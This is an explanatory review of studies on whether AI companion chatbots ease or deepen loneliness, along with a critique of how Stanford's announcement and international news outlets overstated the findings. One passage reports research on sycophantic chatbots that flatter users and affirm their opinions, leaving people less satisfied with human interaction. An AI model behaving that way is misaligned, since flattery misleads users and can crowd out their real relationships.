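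The survey offers some evidence against breakups as a hidden cause of both loneliness and chatbot use. Participants reported major events such as a move, a breakup, a new relationship or the birth of a child. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Depression was not one of these events, and it can last long enough to affect several surveys in a row. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

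The Stanford team's one-year follow-up gives less support to the idea that chatbots cause harm. Zhang and colleagues found that well-being at the start was by far the best predictor of well-being at the end, with a coefficient of about 0.75. After they accounted for starting well-being and later chatbot use, earlier intensity of use had a coefficient of −0.03 (interval −0.13 to 0.06), as did earlier use with companionship as a main purpose (−0.09 to 0.03). A small harm is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

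People who used chatbots heavily at the follow-up had lower well-being, but this is harder to interpret because use and well-being were measured in the same survey. To check how much the timing mattered, the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link between simulated use and later well-being weakened as those points moved closer to the first survey. Unhappiness that leads people to use chatbots would produce this pattern, but a slow harm from earlier use still could too, if people's use changed a lot during the year.

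The follow-up can't establish whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it, because its equations predict later chatbot use from earlier chatbot use and leave out earlier well-being. It does show that people who used chatbots more intensely at the start used them more for companionship later, and that those who first sought companionship went on to use them more intensely. Someone who started using a chatbot for adventure stories may therefore be using it for companionship within a year, and a one-time survey would miss the change.

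Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because many had left the recruitment website. The researchers corrected for differences they could measure, but they can't know how the users who didn't return had fared.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. They identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date. They then compared posts from the year before that date with posts from the year after.

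The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with thousands of people in three other groups. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, a second posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third did not post about AI assistants. The researchers paired people who had posted about as often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress beforehand. Software trained on Reddit forums about loneliness and mental health then estimated how many of each person's posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

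Replika users' posts showed 63% to 106% more loneliness and 28% to 52% more signs of suicidal thoughts than the other groups' posts. These relative differences are large partly because such posts are rare. In a separate regression, the difference in loneliness was only about half a percentage point.

Most of the gap in loneliness also comes from changes in the comparison groups. On average, lonely language hardly increased among Replika users (+0.03), while it became less common in the other groups (−0.30 to −0.47). That could still reflect harm if Replika users would otherwise have improved too, but it is weak evidence that people become lonelier than they were before. The result for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because signs of them became more common among Replika users (+0.12) and less common in each comparison group.

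The starting date is also a problem because someone may have used Replika for months before posting about it, so the "before" year could include time when they were already using it. And nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their starting date, so if the analysis included those forums, some of the extra loneliness measured could come from the new topic. A person who writes that their Replika helped them through a lonely winter may score as lonelier than someone who posts only about films.

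Matching also can't account for a crisis just before someone downloads the app. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users the researchers interviewed often turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, which suggests that such crises are common. One had lost his partner and chose a celebrity chatbot that reminded him of her. His posts might well have become sadder that year even without a chatbot.

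Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, proposes that a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people gradually stop reaching out. The interviews offer some support for this, since users described withdrawal and over-reliance, but users also described a safe place to express themselves and a chance to practice difficult conversations. The researchers do not consider the study a definitive answer on whether emotional support from AI helps or harms.

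### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Random assignment deals with the widower's problem, because bereaved people are about equally likely to end up in each group. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* describes a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, others messaged a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students in the two messaging groups exchanged about eight to ten messages on average, according to Gizmodo.

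Only the students who texted a person reported feeling less lonely afterwards, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Gizmodo mentions some improvement among chatbot users, but they did no better than the students who kept a journal.

Chatting with Sam for two weeks therefore left students no more or less lonely than keeping a journal did. This is evidence against rapid harm, at least from sending a few messages a day to a chatbot designed to be supportive. It also shows that a student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses a conversation that would have made them less lonely, though one who chats with Sam instead of watching television may lose nothing.

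De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found quicker benefits. Participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Their loneliness fell after every session and was lower than a control group's on most days. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, which the researchers attribute to the repeated measurements. The fall over the week is therefore poor evidence of a lasting benefit, though the difference between the groups suggests temporary relief.

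The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it would have left out anyone who found the chats depressing and quit early. This could make the chatbot look better than it was.

In the four-week ChatGPT trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues found no significant overall effects from the kinds of conversation they assigned, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse.

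Participants were randomly assigned topics but chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether longer chats made people lonelier or lonely people had more reason to keep chatting. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

In a larger British project, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also varied the chatbot's behavior. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describes adjusting how strongly a language model sought a relationship with users. In one study, 1,506 people each had a single conversation with the chatbot, and 2,028 signed up for another study with repeated conversations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite the paper among longitudinal studies that found little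 evidence of changes in well-being.

None of these trials supports the idea that ordinary people become noticeably lonelier within a few weeks of daily chatting. They are weaker evidence about people who have talked to the same character for three hours a night for many months.

### A trial that took AI away

Zhao and colleagues, who include several members of the Stanford team, tested the effect of chatbots on people who already used them. Between May and July 2026, they paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants.

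Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. If the groups started out equal, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value was 0.028. The researchers did not correct for testing both loneliness and emotional state because they had registered a separate prediction for each. A simple correction would raise the p-value to just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

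The changes in people's social lives are easier to believe because they appeared in several measures. Participants in the 14-day group had more in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (0.10). In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and the difference grew over the two weeks. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. But 42% of the answers about social life reported little or no change, almost the same share as reported an improvement.

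The trial suggests that using a chatbot can leave people with less human contact, as harm-based explanations predict. But it doesn't test companionship, since productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who can no longer ask ChatGPT for recipes has a reason to call their mother for one, but someone who loses access to a chatbot they regard as a partner may feel bereaved, and the first two weeks could be the loneliest.

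The trial also found no significant change in emotional state or broader psychological well-being. Its well-being questions came from the inventory used in the Character.AI survey, which makes this the outcome most like the Stanford score. Two weeks may be too short to show an effect, or a slightly busier social life may not make people much happier.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for 14 days could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. Some may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). If less lonely people were more likely to leave the one-day group, that group would look lonelier than it was. A statistical correction for dropout gave similar estimates.

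Two weeks after the trial, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the 14-day group. Its members said they were using AI less, but usage records from some participants showed no significant difference between the groups. The lasting benefit may come from habits formed during the break, such as calling a friend for advice, rather than from using AI less afterwards. Part of the difference in loneliness could also be due to who answered the follow-up survey.

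### Why trials and long-term surveys can disagree

A chatbot can ease loneliness for an hour and increase it over a year. Suppose each chat lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale until bedtime, but each month of chatting leads them to see friends slightly less, which raises their usual loneliness by half a point. A researcher who measures loneliness before and after each chat will find a 10-point drop every time. One who surveys the person every four months, in the morning, will find loneliness 2 points higher each time, for a total rise of 6 points after a year. In a two-week trial, the rise would be only a quarter of a point, which is too small to detect with a few hundred people.

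This example assumes that chatbots slowly replace human contact. Two experiments have found early signs of that. Shi and colleagues report that participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial said before and after it whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for people fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, both preferences hardly changed. Because the topics were randomly assigned, talking about personal matters probably caused the shift. But these are stated preferences, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still call a friend when something goes wrong.

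*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that flatter users and affirm their opinions. After three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. If that dissatisfaction lasted and led people to see their friends less, loneliness could follow months later.

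Other uses of chatbots could bring people together. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practiced it with an AI were more likely to then have the conversation than those who talked to the AI about something else. A question about how often someone uses chatbots would not distinguish this kind of use from using a chatbot to avoid the conversation.

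Trials and surveys also make different comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues mainly compared people before and after a chat, while Li compared a chatbot with a journal and with another person. Folk and Dunn compared people who used chatbots for social purposes to different degrees, including many who never did. Even if the chatbot and its effects were the same, the first comparison could show relief after a chat, the second no advantage over the alternatives, and the third more loneliness among people who used chatbots more.

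Trials and surveys of existing users also include different people. Some trial participants would never have sought out a companion, and may lose interest once the payments stop. Existing users chose a character, customized it and kept coming back. They may have more to gain from it, but may also be more likely to let it replace other people.

The findings may also disagree because the surveys are wrong about harm. Depression or another hidden cause could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, and a year of data doesn't remove its influence. Loneliness probably does lead some people to chatbots, since both of Folk and Dunn's measures support this. It is much less certain that chatbot companionship then makes them lonelier, because the best evidence is one survey question in an exploratory study.

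### People who start out lonely

An average effect of zero could hide a benefit for lonely people and a loss for everyone else, or the reverse. In one study of severely lonely Chinese college students, those who talked to Replika had larger decreases in loneliness after one, three and five months (Hedrih, 2025, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*).

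That result counts against the idea that chatbots always harm lonely people over time, and it lasted well beyond the two weeks of Li's trial. But every participant was severely lonely, so the study can't show whether they gained more than less lonely students would have. People chosen for extreme scores also tend to score closer to average later, with or without help, so the relevant result is the difference from the comparison students rather than the fall in loneliness itself.

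The other studies offer little evidence about initial loneliness or the number of confidants. Li's participants were all new students, many of whom had presumably just left their friends behind, and they gained nothing extra from the chatbot. The Reddit study adjusted for earlier signs of loneliness, which makes the groups more alike but doesn't show whether the loneliest users changed most. Folk and Dunn found that more isolated people later used chatbots more, but that doesn't show whether the same amount of use affects them more.

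Zhao and colleagues tested whether some people gained more from giving up AI, but compared them by habits of use rather than by loneliness. The amount of time people usually spent with AI each day made no difference. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. The estimated fall was about 0.2 standard deviations for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and roughly zero for those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer.

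Long use may make a chatbot such a regular part of someone's life that giving it up has a larger effect. Early adopters may also differ from newer users in their jobs or social lives, and the researchers could not assign when people opened their accounts. In either case, having an old account does not indicate a small social circle.

Dunn thinks it is unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that the question is urgent because companies already offer chatbots as a remedy. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor substitute for a meal. By that reasoning, a person with nobody to call might benefit from a chatbot that would harm someone with friends nearby. But the isolated person would also lose the most if the chatbot kept them from making a first friend.

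Researchers could test which comes first by recruiting people with few and many confidants, randomly offering some of them a companion chatbot, and following everyone for at least a year. Yuan and colleagues consider random assignment to a companion neither practical nor ethical, because people adopt these apps for personal and sensitive reasons. Researchers could instead ask existing users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT. This would avoid introducing anyone to a companion, but the people with the fewest confidants might be giving up the only one they talk to every day.

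## How Stanford and the Greek and Argentine press reported the findings

In its announcement of 4 August 2026, Stanford claimed more about isolated users than the published results showed, and news outlets in several countries repeated its claims. Some articles were more careful than the announcement, especially about cause and effect.

### Small circles and heavy use

In the study, among people with small social circles, heavy chatbot users scored about 0.7 points higher on well-being than light users. Alexander Gelfand reported nearly the reverse in his announcement for Stanford HAI. He wrote that intense chatbot use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main motive.

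The first half of the claim is true in one sense, because heavy users with small circles score lower than heavy users with large ones. But the gap between small and large circles is even wider among light users, so heavy use doesn't explain it. The survey doesn't support advising people with few friends to chat less, though they could easily conclude that from the announcement. It also can't show that chatting more would help them.

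There is no published test of the second half. Gelfand may have combined two separate findings: the gap between companionship users and others was wider among heavy users, and people with small social circles had lower well-being.

The line under the headline is closer to the results. It describes lower well-being among people with limited networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. If "emotional support" means companionship, this matches the predicted scores, which are lowest for people with small social circles who use chatbots for companionship.

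Gelfand also warned of a vicious circle in which isolated people are drawn to intense chatbot use, see others less and become lonelier. The survey gives little support to the first step, because people with small social circles did not use chatbots more intensely.

According to the announcement, heavier use went with higher well-being overall, and intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful were among those who scored well. Pride is one of the seven items in the intensity score, and the published results include no comparison between proud heavy users and embarrassed ones.

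### Sharing personal information

According to the announcement, participants who were more willing to share sensitive information with their AI companions tended to have lower well-being. In the study, this was true only of the about 12% who named companionship as their main purpose. For everyone else, the link was very slightly positive. Averaged over the whole sample, the published coefficients imply that a person one standard deviation more comfortable with disclosure scores less than 0.05 points higher on well-being, practically no difference.

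Gelfand called the finding especially striking because confiding in people tends to have the opposite effect. That contrast applies to a small minority of participants.

"Willing" is a fair description of what the survey measured, but the announcement's opening paragraph contains a stronger claim, that opening up to chatbots about personal issues made some people feel worse. A few participants' accounts match that claim, but the researchers did not measure how anyone felt before and after confiding.

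The announcement also gives the impression that researchers asked how willing people were to discuss emotional distress, substance use and suicidal thoughts, but those topics come from the donated chats. The questionnaire asked about personal information in general, so a participant could score high while thinking only of something like a crush on a colleague.

Seeking emotional and social support was a theme in 80.3% of the donated sessions. Another claim, that more than 80% of sessions "revolved around" it, may go too far, because support may have been a small part of many of them. The published percentages imply that at least 48% of sessions included both support and romantic role-play.

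### Yang's remark about loneliness

Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, told Stanford HAI that using chatbots to meet social needs doesn't substitute for human connection, and that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI."

The published results don't include the number of people this happened to, and a one-time survey can't show whether anyone became lonelier. Yang may have been referring to the participants' written comments, but some of those describe chatbots easing loneliness.

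The least accurate sentence in the same article on Stanford's main news site is in the summary box, and it goes further than Yang did. According to the box, users with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots." The survey couldn't show that either, and the questionnaire had no question about who had sought support.

### Two figures for the number of chat donors

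Stanford's announcement reports that 244 people donated chats. That figure appears in an early abstract by Zhang and colleagues, along with 4,363 chat sessions and 413,509 messages. The May 2026 version of the preprint lists 237 donors, 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, and the supplement to the journal article also lists 237 donors. The researchers must have done more than remove seven people, because the number of sessions rose.

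The announcement may therefore draw on the first version of the paper. This would help explain the announcement's emphasis on isolated users, whom the first version's abstract also singled out. But the evidence is circumstantial. Someone on the team could have given Gelfand an old number, and the first version's warning about intense use concerned people with larger networks, not smaller ones.

The discrepancy does not affect the claims about small circles and willingness to share, which depend on the survey of all 1,131 participants. It does hint at where later articles got their information.

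Gelfand also described the donated transcripts as complete, although participants could remove sensitive passages before submitting them.

### Coverage in August

On the day of the announcement, PhillyVoice correctly described the participants as adults but repeated the claim that people willing to share sensitive information had lower well-being, without limiting it to companionship users.

ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) was more accurate on heavy use, reporting that it was not inherently linked to poorer well-being. In Spain, El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) likewise reported that more use does not always mean a worse result. Its headline, which translates as "AI chatbots that promise to fight loneliness may end up making it worse", suggests a causal effect that the survey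 could not establish.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), told readers not to pour their hearts out to AI. The article gives the number of donors as 244, which suggests that its writer worked from Stanford's announcement, and it strengthens several of the announcement's claims:

| Subject | Stanford's announcement | Chinese article | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with small circles | Intense use goes with poor well-being | The fewer friends people have, the more often they chat and the worse they end up feeling | No link between circle size and intensity of use |
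| Companionship as the main motive | The association is strongest | The "more use, less happiness" effect doubles | About the same well-being at every level of intensity |
| Yang's remark | People feel more lonely "engaging with AI" | People feel lonelier after talking to AI | No measurement before and after a chat |

The Chinese word for "doubles" can also loosely mean "gets much stronger", so the writer may not have meant it literally, but neither meaning fits the study.

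### The Greek articles

The lifestyle site jenny.gr published *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026) on 13 September. It correctly reported that people with smaller social circles were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but didn't mention how small the difference was. It added that these people more often felt lonely, were less satisfied with their lives and had a weaker sense of belonging to a community.

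That is probably true, but it is more specific than the published findings, which relate network size only to the overall well-being score.

Jenny.gr also gave the clearest warning about causation of any outlet. It quoted Yutong Zhang as saying that AI may not be the cause of people's problems but may not make them happier either, which fits the results well. The site was less cautious in its headline, where it said that using AI for companionship affects people's mental health.

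The article went beyond the study by quoting Samantha Hill, a psychotherapist in New Jersey, who argued that disagreement and tension help people grow and that chatbots can't offer a hug or share someone's sadness. The Stanford survey did not test whether an absence of conflict explains lower well-being. The article also cited a September 2026 Elon University survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The survey covered a much broader group than Character.AI users, and the 27% figure doesn't show how many people have the low well-being found in the Stanford sample.

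Jenny.gr and El Español described relationships with chatbots as growing over time from curiosity or entertainment into something more personal. The original survey could not show this, though the team's one-year follow-up offers some support. Zhang made the modest claim to the Greek site that a person may form a close relationship with a chatbot without setting out to do so.

Other Greek sites repeated the story. A short item on a sister page, gazzetta.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά*, reproduced the opening and sent readers to jenny.gr for the rest. Madata.gr credited Gazzetta and gave the same figures. The three items therefore do not independently confirm each other. All three give the number of donors as 237, so their information probably comes from the later version of the paper rather than from Stanford's announcement.

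The findings changed slightly in the retelling. Jenny.gr had reported loneliness, lower life satisfaction and weaker belonging among people with small circles. Madata.gr reported them among people who had small circles and also used chatbots for companionship, which makes the chatbots seem more important. It also blamed a "lack of limits" on people's use of AI, though the study did not compare people who set themselves limits with people who didn't. Like Gazzetta's short item, Madata.gr's article omitted Zhang's caution about cause.

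### El Cronista

The Colombian edition of El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, focused on people telling chatbots their personal problems. It stated that the results do not show that AI causes loneliness. Its headline used a phrase meaning "may be associated", but the article's web address contains the stronger "could increase".

The article first reports that people with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship, that companionship went with lower well-being, and that this link was stronger with intense use and more sharing. This matches the results based on people's stated main purpose, except that the survey measured ease of sharing rather than how much people shared. A few paragraphs later, the article repeats a version of Stanford's mistake, saying that intense use went with lower well-being among people with small networks.

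That second claim reverses which people report lower well-being, and the caution about cause does not correct this error.

### An incident monitor and a law firm

The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, makes the most explicit claim of harm. According to the entry, chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm", and the study's data are evidence that harm has already occurred. The monitor therefore lists the study as an incident rather than a hazard, its category for harm that could happen.

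A one-time survey can't support this classification. The page labels the text as AI-generated and carries a notice that the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. But anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see how often AI hurts people would count this correlation as a confirmed case.

Gibbs Mura, an American law firm, published an article on 24 August headlined *Stanford Study finds AI Companions may Exacerbate Loneliness in Children and Teens* (2026), but every participant in the study was an adult. The article also argues that children are especially likely to mistake a chatbot's responses for a real relationship. That may be true, but the Stanford survey offers no evidence either way, and its results may not apply to minors.

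Gibbs Mura has an interest in the subject, since on the same page it invites parents to come forward if a chatbot has harmed their child and tells them they may be entitled to compensation. The firm also repeats, almost word for word, the claim in Stanford's summary box that people with small networks felt lonelier after seeking support, but it tells readers that the research does not mean every chatbot interaction causes harm.
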